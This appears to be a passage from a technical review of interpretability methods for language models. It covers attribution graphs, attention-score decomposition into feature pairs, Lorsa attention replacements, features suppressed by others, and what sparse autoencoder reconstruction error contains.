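The scores treat every ungrouped feature as error, so grouping more features raises them. For the swaps, the researchers took a question about a city in another state, suppressed the features for that state, and amplified the grouped features from the Dallas graph. A swap succeeded if the model answered "Austin". Swaps using random features never succeeded, and swaps using the most influential features, chosen without regard to their labels, succeeded for at most 6 of the 49 states.

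Both groupings contain features that can steer the model towards Austin. Probe prompting used more than 20 times as many features as the human grouping but succeeded only two more times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The swap test therefore supports both groupings but doesn't show which one better describes what the model did.

Across four kinds of factual question, the researchers ran 44,596 interventions. The table shows how often they managed to swap one answer for another:

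| Question | Pairs tested | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of the book a character appears in | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

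The labelled groups beat both controls every time, but these are best-case success rates. For each pair, the researchers tried up to seven combinations of concepts, such as the state alone or the state and its capital. If the swap failed at the default strength, they searched for a strength that worked. They also searched over strengths for the controls, so the comparison is still informative. But choosing one combination and one strength in advance would probably succeed less often.

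Birardi and Paulo can't tell whether the grouping, the graph or the transcoder causes the low rate for paintings, because nobody has labelled those graphs by hand for comparison.

Even in the Dallas graph, 724 of the 1,182 features the researchers examined didn't belong to any supernode. The researchers tested the rules only on two-step factual questions. The rules depend on a list of English function words, and this approach didn't transfer cleanly to French.

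### Graphs of longer prompts

Every source of ambiguity gets worse as prompts get longer. Each node is a feature at a particular token, so a feature active on five tokens appears as five nodes. A prompt with ten times as many tokens has about ten times as many feature nodes and up to about a hundred times as many edges, because the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of nodes.

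For Haiku, the graph of a 100-token prompt would have about 23,500 feature nodes. In their study of planning, Hanna and Ameisen kept only the 7,500 most influential feature nodes, because larger graphs were hard to fit in memory and they thought the rest were unlikely to matter. Like pruning, such a limit can remove a step that is spread across many weak features.

A person reading the graph of a long prompt also has more possible explanations to compare. In a short prompt, only one word may be able to account for a feature's activation, but in a long one the same concept may occur in several places, and the reader has to decide whether these occurrences play the same role.

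### Several circuits for one task

Researchers often compare graphs from several prompts to find the mechanism behind a type of question. If the graphs differ, the dictionary may have split a common mechanism into different features, or the model may use different mechanisms. Franco, Tassis and colleagues used a method that doesn't use a dictionary and found evidence that the mechanisms do differ (*Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, 2026).

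The researchers studied a standard task called indirect object identification. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the natural next word is "Kelly". They wrote 15 templates with different wording and used each with both orders of the names, so the correct name came first in half of the prompts. With 100 examples of each combination, they had 3,000 prompts.

They tested GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, and traced a separate circuit for each prompt that a model answered correctly. These circuits aren't attribution graphs. They show which signals from earlier parts of the model cause an attention head to attend to a particular word. To compare two circuits, the researchers listed their components as sets $A$ and $B$ and calculated the Jaccard distance:

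$$d(A, B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The distance ranges from 0 for identical circuits to 1 for circuits with no components in common. If two circuits have ten components each and share five, the distance is 1 − 5/15, or about 0.67.

No model used a single circuit for the whole task. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits formed two families according to the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, which has a similar size and architecture, they grouped mainly by the wording of the template. In Gemma-2-2B, they did not divide cleanly in either way.

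In GPT-2 Small, the researchers could partly explain the difference. When the correct name came second, as in the Jack and Kelly example, four attention heads marked it as the second item in a pair. This couldn't work when the correct name came first, so the model relied on more general cues about sentence structure. The same later head moved the correct name to the output in both cases, but very different signals directed it.

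A diagram that shows only which components are involved can hide this kind of difference. The families were clearest when Franco and colleagues compared the specific signal each connection carried, and less distinct when they compared only the components or the connections between them. A broad supernode in an attribution graph could similarly make two mechanisms look alike.

The researchers suggest summarising each family with its most typical circuit, the one with the smallest average distance to the others. This works best if the families are distinct. In Gemma, circuits for the same template differed from each other, on average, almost as much as circuits from the whole set did, so a typical circuit may represent the others poorly.

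Many of the signals are also hard to interpret. The researchers had a language model describe each signal, then tested whether the description fitted text that strongly activated the signal better than it fitted random text. By this test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small had a reliable description, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2-2B.

The method uses no transcoder, so feature splitting can't cause the variation between circuits. But we don't know whether attribution graphs of the same prompts would form the same families, because they show different parts of the computation than these circuits do. The researchers also traced Gemma's circuits for a few prompts from other tasks, including the Dallas prompt. However, they looked for families only in indirect object identification, and only among prompts that a model answered correctly.

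## Attention choices and suppressed features that the graph leaves out

A standard attribution graph doesn't show why the model attended to one word instead of another, or which features affected the answer by staying inactive. Error nodes show where a path breaks, but they don't mark these omissions. The completeness and replacement scores don't count them as error either, so a graph can score well and still omit the step that decided the answer.

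### Choosing a position and moving its content

An attention head's query-key (QK) computation determines which positions the head reads from, and its output-value (OV) computation determines what information it copies from them.

To choose, the head multiplies the residual stream at the current position, $x_q$, by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query. It multiplies the residual stream at each available position, $x_k$, by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. The attention score of a position is the dot product of the query and that position's key:

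$$s_{qk} = (W_Q x_q)^T (W_K x_k) = x_q^T\, W_{QK}\, x_k, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$$

Models usually divide this score by a constant, left out here. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, which add up to 1:

$$A_{qk} = \frac{e^{s_{qk}}}{\sum_{j \le q} e^{s_{qj}}}$$

To move the content, the head multiplies each $x_k$ by two more matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, scales the results by the attention weights, and adds them to the residual stream at the current position:

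$$\text{head output at } q = \sum_{k \le q} A_{qk}\, W_O W_V\, x_k$$

An attribution graph traces the OV computation and takes the attention weights $A_{qk}$ as given. If a head at "is" gives "Dallas" a weight of 0.8, the edge includes 0.8 times whatever the OV matrices extract from the Dallas features, but the graph doesn't explain why the weight is 0.8.

A word that matters mainly by directing attention can look irrelevant in an attribution graph. In the graph for the acronym of the "National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" has minimal influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mostly through attention patterns. If they are right, the graph omits that influence, and no error node marks the omission.

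The standard graph also doesn't show which attention heads carried the influence between two nodes, because each edge sums every path through attention that connects them. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) treat this as a second gap and propose a method meant to fill both.

### Aunt Sally and the end of World War II

Ameisen and colleagues focused their original case studies on prompts where attention wasn't central to the computation. They also found many prompts where frozen attention made the graphs "essentially useless", and they describe two of them.

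The first prompt is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". In the graph, edges run from "Sally" features at the first mention of the name to "say Sally" features and to the "Sally" logit. This is correct but uninformative, since anyone could guess that the name came from earlier in the prompt. We want to know why the model attended to "Sally" and not to "visiting" or "sad", which the graph doesn't show.

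Researchers could already explain this behaviour well in very small models with two attention layers and no MLPs. These models learn induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it. An earlier head records at "Sally" that the previous word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", the induction head finds that record and copies "Sally". Haiku's graph shows the copying but not the matching. Even a perfect transcoder wouldn't add the matching, because that step happens in the attention layers. Ameisen and colleagues concede that the graph could count as a step backwards here, since older methods could explain the match.

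The second prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this answer to the "B" token and to a feature that is active on the tokens after "(b)". This shows that the letter came from the second option, but not how the model determined that 1945 was the right year. This failure is worse than the first because the missing mechanism is much harder to guess.

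Ameisen and colleagues investigated by hand and found three features that seem to be active on the correct answer to multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these "correct answer" features played a crucial part. They proposed a mechanism with four steps:

1. Attention copies information about the letter B to the "1945" token.
2. A "correct answer" feature becomes active at "1945".
3. At the end of the prompt, a head searches for a correct answer, attends to "1945", and copies the information about B.
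4. Later heads use this information to attend to the "B" token itself.

Alternatively, the model may attach a shared tag to "B" and "1945" and use it to attend directly to "B". The two explanations differ mainly in why heads attend where they do, which the standard graph omits.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues use the fact that an attention score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each of the two residual streams when we hold the other fixed. We can therefore write each stream as a sum of features and multiply out the product, just as $(a + b)(c + d)$ becomes four terms.

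They get the features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the residual stream. Let feature $i$ have activation $a_i$ at the query position and decoder vector $u_i$, let feature $j$ have activation $a'_j$ at the key position, let $b$ be the SAE's constant bias, and let $e$ be whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct:

$$x_q = \sum_i a_i u_i + b + e_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j a'_j u_j + b + e_k$$

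Substituting these sums into the formula for the score gives

$$s_{qk} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, a'_j \left(u_i^T W_{QK}\, u_j\right) + \text{terms that include } b \text{ or } e$$

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives a similar split. The factor in brackets depends only on the model's weights and the dictionary, so it is the same for every prompt. The activations determine how much each pair counts on a particular prompt.

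Suppose a "Mary" feature has an activation of 2 at the query position, a "token after 'Mary'" feature has an activation of 3 at the key position, and the factor for this pair is 0.5. The pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the attention score. If all other pairs together add 1.5, the bias terms add 0.5, and the error terms subtract 1, the score is 4. A researcher can sort the terms by size and read the largest ones.

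The split is exact, except that it treats any normalisation before the head as linear. But as with the local replacement model, an exact sum can still be impossible to interpret, and this one is if most of the score comes from terms that include $e$.

The number of terms is a serious problem. With 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for each pair of positions. A 100-token prompt has 5,050 pairs of positions, counting each token paired with itself, so that head has about 50 million terms. Ameisen and colleagues anticipated this problem when they suggested the approach. Researchers can use the approach only if a few terms dominate and they know which heads and positions to examine.

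### Dividing an edge among heads

Kamath and colleagues find the relevant attention heads by calculating how much each one contributes to an edge. This calculation is impractical in an ordinary transcoder graph because an edge can cross many layers. If an edge crosses five layers with 12 heads each, and a route can also skip a layer's attention, there are 13⁵, or 371,293, possible routes between two features.

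They avoid the problem by putting features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. They tried three ways to do this. Two, a transcoder-like replacement for attention and SAEs on the output of attention layers, accumulated so much reconstruction error across layers that error nodes dominated the results. They therefore chose the third, which uses SAEs on the residual stream and draws edges between features in adjacent layers.

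Each of these edges has a part that runs through attention, a part that runs through the MLP, and a part that continues directly along the residual stream. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ with activations $a_s$ and $a_t$ and decoder vectors $v_s$ and $v_t$, the attention part is

$$\sum_{h} a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^T\, W_O^h W_V^h\, v_s\right) A^h_{ts}$$

where $A^h_{ts}$ is the weight that head $h$ at the target's position gives to the source's position. Each term in the sum is a head loading. If the attention part of an edge is 5 and one head contributes 4, a researcher would look up that head's score between the two positions and split it into feature pairs.

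This choice makes the MLPs harder to trace. Unlike transcoders, SAEs on the residual stream don't replace the MLP between them, so Kamath and colleagues approximate its effect with gradients, which measure how the output would respond to very small changes. They warn that the resulting edges may be uninterpretable or apply only to the exact prompt studied. Their graphs explain more about attention than the earlier ones, but possibly less about the MLPs.

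### Results on prompts that earlier graphs could not explain

On the Aunt Sally prompt, a small set of attention heads moved the name from its first mention to the second "Aunt". The largest terms in their attention scores suggested that the heads selected the name in two overlapping ways, as a name and as the name of an aunt or uncle.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues used between 3% and 10% of the model's heads, selected for their high loadings. At the "Sally" token, they removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features, but only from the QK computation of those heads. Haiku stopped copying "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt. The experiment is persuasive because the heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it.

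The researchers think they had to change so many heads because later heads compensate when an earlier one stops attending. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many. An explanation of one head's attention may therefore cover only part of why the model gave its answer.

The analysis also found the earlier step, in which the model records at "Sally" that the previous word was "Aunt". The attention heads that do this responded mainly to a first name at the query position paired with a title, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", at the key position. The analysis leaves out word order and distance, which should matter when a text mentions several people with titles.

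A variant with "Aunt Mary Sue" shows why it helps to look at pairs of features. When Haiku reached the second "Mary" and predicted "Sue", one strong term paired "Mary" with "token after 'Mary'", and another paired "name of aunt/uncle" features at both positions. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", were weak. Separate lists of the important features at each position wouldn't have shown which features worked together.

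Haiku completes the French prompt 'Le contraire de "petit" est "' ("The opposite of 'small' is") with "grand". The original graph had edges from "small" features to "large" features but didn't show how one became the other. The new analysis traced these edges to a limited set of attention heads. Suppressing the "opposite" features in the queries made the model much less likely to answer "grand", and it began to give synonyms of "petit", such as "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect. These results support the earlier guess that some heads turn a concept into its opposite.

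For the World War II question, the heads that carried "B" tended to attend to positions with "correct answer" features. Part of this tendency came from the query-side bias, which doesn't depend on the prompt. Features that signal the need for a multiple-choice answer strengthened the tendency. Kamath and colleagues tested this mechanism by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C.

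They then tried to explain how the model had identified 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" features seemed to combine "1945" features at that token with "end of World War 2" features in the question, but error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens, so they could not trace the step further. The attention analysis explained how the model found the option marked as correct, but how it recalled the date remained partly hidden.

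Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when the question has "red" instead. Tracing back from each answer led to different features, "plausible properties of things" for "Yes" and "discordant statements" for "No". Both received strong input from fairly generic features at "banana", and the differences between those inputs didn't explain why the answers differed.

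The difference was in which heads carried the information, and a graph that adds all heads together can't show that. What Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads carried it when the colour fitted the banana, and discordance heads carried it when the colour didn't fit. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the attention scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, while "red" and "banana" did the reverse.

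To test the explanation, researchers strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads on the yellow prompt. Attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling a single head's output was also enough to change the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" took stronger steering than the reverse, possibly because several concordance heads each check a different aspect of a statement, while one mismatch is enough to reject it.

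The same heads also distinguished "18+5=23?" from "18+6=23?". The model seemed to use features for numbers separated by an interval of 5 to check whether the second number fitted. The researchers found no clear evidence that it first worked out the sum and then compared it with 23, though a reader of a standard graph might easily assume that it did.

### What a score doesn't explain about attention

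A high attention score doesn't guarantee a high attention weight, because the weight also depends on the scores of other positions. Suppose a head can attend to only two positions, with scores of 4 and 2. The softmax gives them weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the second score rises to 5, the first position's weight falls to 0.27, although its own score and all the feature pairs that produce it are unchanged. To explain why the model attended to one word, we may also need to know why it didn't attend to the others.

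Some terms in the attention score also look important but don't affect which position the head attends to. A term that pairs a query feature with the constant bias on the key side adds the same amount to every position's score, which cancels out because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. A term that pairs a key feature with the bias on the query side doesn't cancel, because key features vary between positions. The general tendency to attend to correct answers comes from these terms.

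Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms, including negative ones, for every position, but they have no automatic way to pick out the features that kept attention away from a competing word, so a person has to search for them. Many current models use rotary position embeddings, which change the QK computation according to the distance between tokens, so part of the score depends on information that isn't in the residual stream. The researchers expect the method can be extended to these models.

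*Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a LessWrong post, describes a way to account for the competition during training. Its dictionaries reconstruct queries and keys, and the training loss compares the resulting attention pattern with the original one. Two further losses pair reconstructed queries with the model's own keys, and reconstructed keys with its own queries. Without them, training could rotate the reconstructed queries and keys together, which would leave every dot product unchanged but make the queries and keys unlike the model's own. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) proposes a way to find QK features without training.

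The case studies show that feature-pair attribution can explain prompts on which the original method failed. But Kamath and colleagues describe these studies as first attempts and give no success rate, so we can't tell how far the method would raise the one-quarter figure.

### Replacing the attention layers

Analysing the original heads one at a time could also be misleading. Just as a model may spread a concept over many neurons, it may spread one attention behaviour over several heads and use one head for several behaviours, which researchers call attention superposition. If this is common, each head's score combines several reasons for attending and reflects only part of each.

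In *Progress on Attention*, a report on preliminary experiments at Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that attention computations can be spread across several heads. They trained multi-token transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. These resemble ordinary transcoders, except that each feature moves between positions using its own fixed mixture of the original heads. When the researchers limited each feature to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features also looked worse, often attending between words that seemed unrelated.

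Multi-token transcoders show what information moves and where, but they can't explain the attention patterns because they reuse the original ones. Jermyn and colleagues tried two approaches that could explain the patterns. In one, they trained a new attention layer with many simple heads to imitate the original layer. Some of the new heads were interpretable, but they ran into training problems they couldn't solve.

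In the other approach, called QK diagonalization, each query feature interacts with only one key feature, which avoids the huge number of pairs. With the simplest form, however, the researchers struggled to get the normalised error in the attention pattern down to about 0.25 with a reasonable number of active features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the method's performance, and adding more didn't reduce the error. They suspected that such simple pairs can't represent attention patterns faithfully and moved on to more complex ones.

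He, Wang and colleagues had more success training a replacement for each attention layer in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025). Their replacement, low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), has thousands of small heads. Each head writes in only one direction in the residual stream, so a single number describes its output at a token. Only the heads with the largest outputs stay active, much as only a few transcoder features do.

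| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters in original attention | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters in Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

Lorsa has eight times as many parameters as the layers it replaces. About a quarter of the learned attention units were spread across several original heads, which again suggests attention superposition. He and colleagues used an automated test on Pythia-160M to compare how easy Lorsa heads and SAE features were to interpret. In 24 layer-by-layer comparisons, Lorsa heads were easier to interpret in 6, harder in 3, and not significantly different in 15.

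On "36+62=" in Llama-3.1-8B, three Lorsa heads brought the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Together they identify the number exactly, because 36 is the only number that all three respond to.

Lorsa breaks down what attention heads write more finely than how they choose which words to attend to. He et al. found that performance fell significantly when they simplified the QK computation, so each Lorsa head keeps queries and keys of the original size. To save parameters, groups of 64 or 128 heads share QK weights. To find out why a Lorsa head attended to a word, a researcher still has to split its attention score into contributions from pairs of features.

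The graphs for Qwen3-1.7B based on OpenMOSS's work combine these methods. OpenMOSS calls the system behind them a complete replacement model because it replaces both the MLPs and the attention layers. Lin and colleagues explain that selecting an attention node displays the features and feature pairs that contributed most to its attention. They give no completeness or replacement scores for these graphs, so it is unclear how much of the computation the nodes cover.

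Scores for graphs that replace the attention layers wouldn't be directly comparable with those of standard graphs. A standard graph uses the model's own attention layers, which add no reconstruction error. Replacing these layers introduces new error nodes. If each step keeps 90% of the influence, adding three replaced attention layers to a path with three MLP steps lowers the share that survives from 73% to 53%. A graph with replaced attention layers could explain more of the computation and still score lower, because its score includes losses that a standard graph's score leaves out.

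Researchers can also change the model itself to make its attention easier to follow. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse. The researchers compared ten pruned attribution graphs from short tasks and counted the pairs of positions and the heads needed to account for 90% of the influence that attention carries between features. The ordinary model needed 16.1 times as many pairs and 3.4 times as many heads as the sparse one. In one example, five heads accounted for 80% of that influence in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the ordinary model.

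These figures measure how concentrated the attention is, not how much of it a person can explain. The simpler graphs describe the modified GPT-2, and the original may reach the same answers in a different way.

### Features that matter because they are inactive

Second, the graph leaves out features that other features have switched off. Anthropic researchers studying hallucination in Claude 3.5 Haiku found "can't answer" features that encourage the model to decline a question. Features for familiar people and for questions with known answers suppress them. Haiku can therefore answer a question about Michael Jordan partly because these features have switched off the "can't answer" features.

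Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives +3 from the form of a question and −5 from features for Michael Jordan. Its total input is −2, so it stays inactive. The graph leaves out inactive features, so it shows neither this feature nor the −5 edge that suppresses it. If we removed the Jordan features, the input would rise to +3 and the feature could change the answer.

Leaving a suppressed feature out of the graph doesn't create a reconstruction error. When the original model answers a question, the transcoder correctly leaves the "can't answer" feature at zero, and its output can match the original model's exactly. A graph could therefore omit the feature and still have a completeness score of 1. A better dictionary wouldn't help, because the current one already contains the feature.

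Attribution graphs can also miss the effect of a head not attending to a word, just as they miss suppressed features. If a head gives a word almost no weight, it carries little influence from that word, and pruning will probably remove the edge. In the banana example, the "yellow" and "banana" pair works partly by keeping the discordance heads from attending. A graph that shows only what the heads carried would leave this out.

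Suppression is especially important for explaining mistakes. When a model invents an answer about an unfamiliar person, the most important part of the explanation may be why its "can't answer" features were inactive. A standard graph shows where the invented answer came from, but it leaves out inactive features and so can't show why they were off.

### Finding the relevant inactive features

Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph if they already suspect that it matters, but one of the main attractions of attribution graphs is that they can reveal mechanisms nobody had thought to look for. Adding all inactive features isn't practical. With Haiku's largest CLT, even a ten-token prompt has almost 300 million combinations of an inactive feature and a position. Nearly all of them are irrelevant, as a feature for Russian grammar would be in a question about basketball.

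Ameisen and colleagues narrowed the search to features that were active on at least one of two paired prompts, one about a person familiar to the model and one about a person who wasn't. In one pair, these were Michael Jordan and an invented person, Michael Batkin. The "can't answer" features are active on the Batkin prompt, so they become candidates for the Jordan graph even though they are inactive on the Jordan prompt. A researcher can then check which features active on the Jordan prompt suppress them.

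The researchers expect such contrastive pairs to be important in many future studies, but the method depends on choosing a good contrast. Comparing Jordan with Batkin reveals features related to whether a person is familiar, but it would probably miss a suppressed feature that is inactive for both names. The prompts also differ in irrelevant ways, so features that respond to the spelling of "Batkin" would appear in the comparison even if they were unrelated to declining to answer. Using several pairs helps, because a feature that depends on familiarity should reappear with other names.

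Ameisen and colleagues also suggest a search that needs no second prompt. Researchers could remove active features one at a time and record which inactive ones become active. In the example above, removing the group of Jordan features would reveal the "can't answer" feature. But if two separate features each suppressed the "can't answer" feature by 4, its input would be 3 − 8 = −5, and removing either one would only raise it to −1. The search would miss the feature because either source of suppression is enough to keep it inactive. Testing every pair of active features would catch this case, but even a ten-token prompt for Haiku has nearly 2.8 million pairs.

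Suppression is also hard to find by looking at the connections between features across all prompts. Many of these connections are interference, meaning they exist in the weights but play no useful part in practice. Researchers can try to filter out interference by keeping only connections between features that are often active together. But if one feature consistently switches off another, the two are rarely or never active together, so this filter removes the suppressive connection too.

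## What the reconstruction error contains

An attribution graph doesn't show frozen attention or suppressed features, but it does show reconstruction error, as error nodes. The graph shows how strongly each error node affects the answer but not what the node represents. Researchers may eventually be able to turn error nodes into readable steps, depending on what the transcoder missed.

The forum post *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* lists several possible reasons for the errors of sparse autoencoders (SAEs): poor training, too few active features, a dense part of the signal, or a wrong assumption about how models represent things. Together with the possibility that the error is only noise, these suggest three hypotheses, which predict different results:

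| The error consists of | If the dictionary grows | If researchers remove the error |
|---|---|---|
| Noise that the model doesn't use | The error levels off above zero | The output changes no more than after a random change of the same size |
| Rare features the dictionary hasn't learned | The error keeps falling | Answers that need those features get worse |
| Computation that sparse features can't express well | The error levels off above zero | Many kinds of answer get worse |

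Neither test alone can distinguish all the hypotheses. Growing the dictionary doesn't separate noise from inexpressible computation, and removing the error doesn't clearly separate inexpressible computation from rare features. Different hypotheses can also be true of different parts of the error.

### Why the output stays right

The local replacement model matches the original's output because researchers add back, as fixed quantities, whatever the transcoder's reconstruction $\hat{y}$ missed. In the original model, however, the MLP computed the missing part from its input $x$, as it did the rest:

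$$e(x) = \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}(x)$$

The graph keeps the value of $e$ on one prompt but drops its dependence on $x$, so it shows how the error affects the answer but not what caused the error. Suppose that features add 3 to the "Austin" logit and an error node adds 2. If we suppress the Dallas features in the local replacement model, the 3 may fall to 0, but the error node still adds 2. In the original model, that 2 may also have come from "Dallas", in which case it would have changed too.

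### Errors compared with random changes

In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors in GPT-2 small behave like noise. He replaced the residual stream at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and, in a separate run, moved it the same distance in a random direction. He then measured how much each change affected the next-token probabilities, using the KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_k P(k)\, \log\frac{P(k)}{Q(k)}$$

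$P(k)$ is the original probability of token $k$, and $Q(k)$ is its probability after the change. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same. The reconstructions changed the output 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random moves, which was surprising because both were equally far from the original activation.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, got the same result but argued that the comparison was unfair. Residual stream activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a completely random direction ignores this. They therefore used directions given by the difference between two real activations from other text, or between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real ones. Over about 2 million tokens, shifting the residual stream in these directions had an average effect generally close to that of the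 SAE errors, although the match varied considerably between layers.

So SAE errors affect the output more than noise spread evenly over all directions, but they aren't unusually damaging. They seem to lie in directions that the model uses, as missed features would. The test rules out only evenly spread noise, because noise with the same covariance as real activity would also have affected the output more.

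The size of an error is also a poor guide to its effect. Lee and Heimersheim tested SAEs trained to preserve the model's output instead of its internal activity. These SAEs tend to leave large errors that barely change the output. Small errors can have large effects. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which researchers split a model's representation of a concept into two parts. One part held about 6% to 7% of the variance and lay along directions that strongly affect which words the model is likely to produce. Replacing this part with the corresponding part of another concept put the other concept among the top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the researchers replaced the much larger remainder. The experiment didn't measure whether dictionaries miss the influential part, and Shi and colleagues found no independent replication.

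*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) tested whether real activations are just collections of SAE features. When researchers move a real activation slightly, the output hardly changes at first, so each real activation sits on a kind of plateau. The study built artificial activations from SAE features, matching some statistical and geometric properties of real combinations. These resembled real activations more closely than simpler mixtures did, but still had no plateaus. Real activations therefore have some structure that these mixtures lack, which could come from missing features or from relations between features.

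### Removing the errors from a circuit

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) included error nodes in a circuit a year before attribution graphs did. The team used Pythia-70M, a very small open model, and trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer. The errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance.

The model had to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete" and not with "managers". To find the circuit, Marks and colleagues estimated how much the model's preference for one verb form would change if they gave each feature or error node its value from a similar phrase with a singular subject instead of a plural one, or the reverse. They kept the nodes with the largest effects and replaced all the others with their average values. The faithfulness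 of the resulting circuit $C$ is

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the average preference for the right verb form, $M$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node set to its average. If the full model scores 4, the empty circuit 0 and the chosen circuit 3, the faithfulness is 0.75.

Circuits of fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the model's performance, whereas circuits made from neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to recover half. But removing the error nodes in the residual stream made performance collapse, and even large circuits couldn't recover it fully. Removing the errors in the MLP and attention outputs did less harm. Removing a residual-stream error loses part of the running total from all earlier layers, while removing an MLP error loses only part of what one layer adds.

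However, the errors alone can't produce the right verb. When Marks and colleagues removed just a few important features and left every error node in place, the model could no longer do the task, so it needs both the features and the errors. Error nodes also accounted for a smaller share of the total effect in circuits built with better SAEs, which suggests that SAEs can learn some of what the errors contain.

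Independent researchers later repeated the removal on Gemma-2-2B. Removing most residual-stream errors at the last word lowered faithfulness to 0.13. Restoring 25 features in layer 18 to their original values raised it to about 0.6, and restoring as few as three features in each layer from 16 to 21 brought it back completely. The errors may have carried intermediate steps in computing those later features. But restoring features close to the output can also supply the answer regardless of how the model normally computes it, so the experiment doesn't show what the errors contained.

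These removal experiments are strong evidence that the model uses some of the error. They don't show whether the part it uses consists of features that a better dictionary would learn.

### What larger dictionaries leave behind

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, addressed that question by splitting SAE errors in two. They used published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and about 247,000 activations from the Pile. For each SAE, they looked for the matrix $b$ that best predicts the error from the model's activity $x$:

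$$\text{linear error} = b\,x, \qquad \text{nonlinear error} = \bigl(x - \mathrm{SAE}(x)\bigr) - b\,x$$

If the dictionary lacks a feature, that feature's contribution is still in the activation $x$, and multiplying $x$ by a matrix can often recover it. Missing features should therefore show up mainly as linear error, the part of the error that such a matrix can predict from $x$. The matrix explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the errors, depending on the SAE. The length of the error was easier to predict, with a linear probe explaining 70% to 95% of its variance. Larger SAEs also tended to do poorly on the same tokens as smaller ones, so the errors are far from random.

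The two parts behaved differently as dictionaries grew. In the middle layers, the linear error shrank, but the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as long as the number of active features did. (In some other layers it fell a little.) For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues quote the fitted curve for the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) in a dictionary with $D$ features:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = 0.186 + 2.708\, D^{-0.317}$$

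With 16,000 features, this gives an FVU of about 31%, and with 1 million features about 22%. Even an infinitely large dictionary would leave 18.6%. At 16,000 features, the linear and nonlinear errors are about equal, so we can roughly divide the 31%:

| Part of the error | Share of total variance |
|---|---|
| Features that larger dictionaries would learn | about 13% |
| Linear error that would remain | about 3% |
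| Nonlinear error | about 16% |

On these figures, features not yet learned make up about 40% of the error. The estimate relies on extrapolation, and Shi and colleagues warn that the fitted constant isn't proof of a lower limit for every method. The power law that Zhuo and colleagues fitted for their cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) has no such constant, but they varied the dictionary size only by a factor of four. A curve that levels off can look like a slow power law over such a narrow range.

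Engels and colleagues also checked whether the nonlinear error contains ordinary features. They took the error from one SAE and trained a new SAE on its linear part and another on its nonlinear part. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its features scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. These small differences support the claim that nonlinear error contains fewer features that the original SAE missed, but they hardly show that it contains none.

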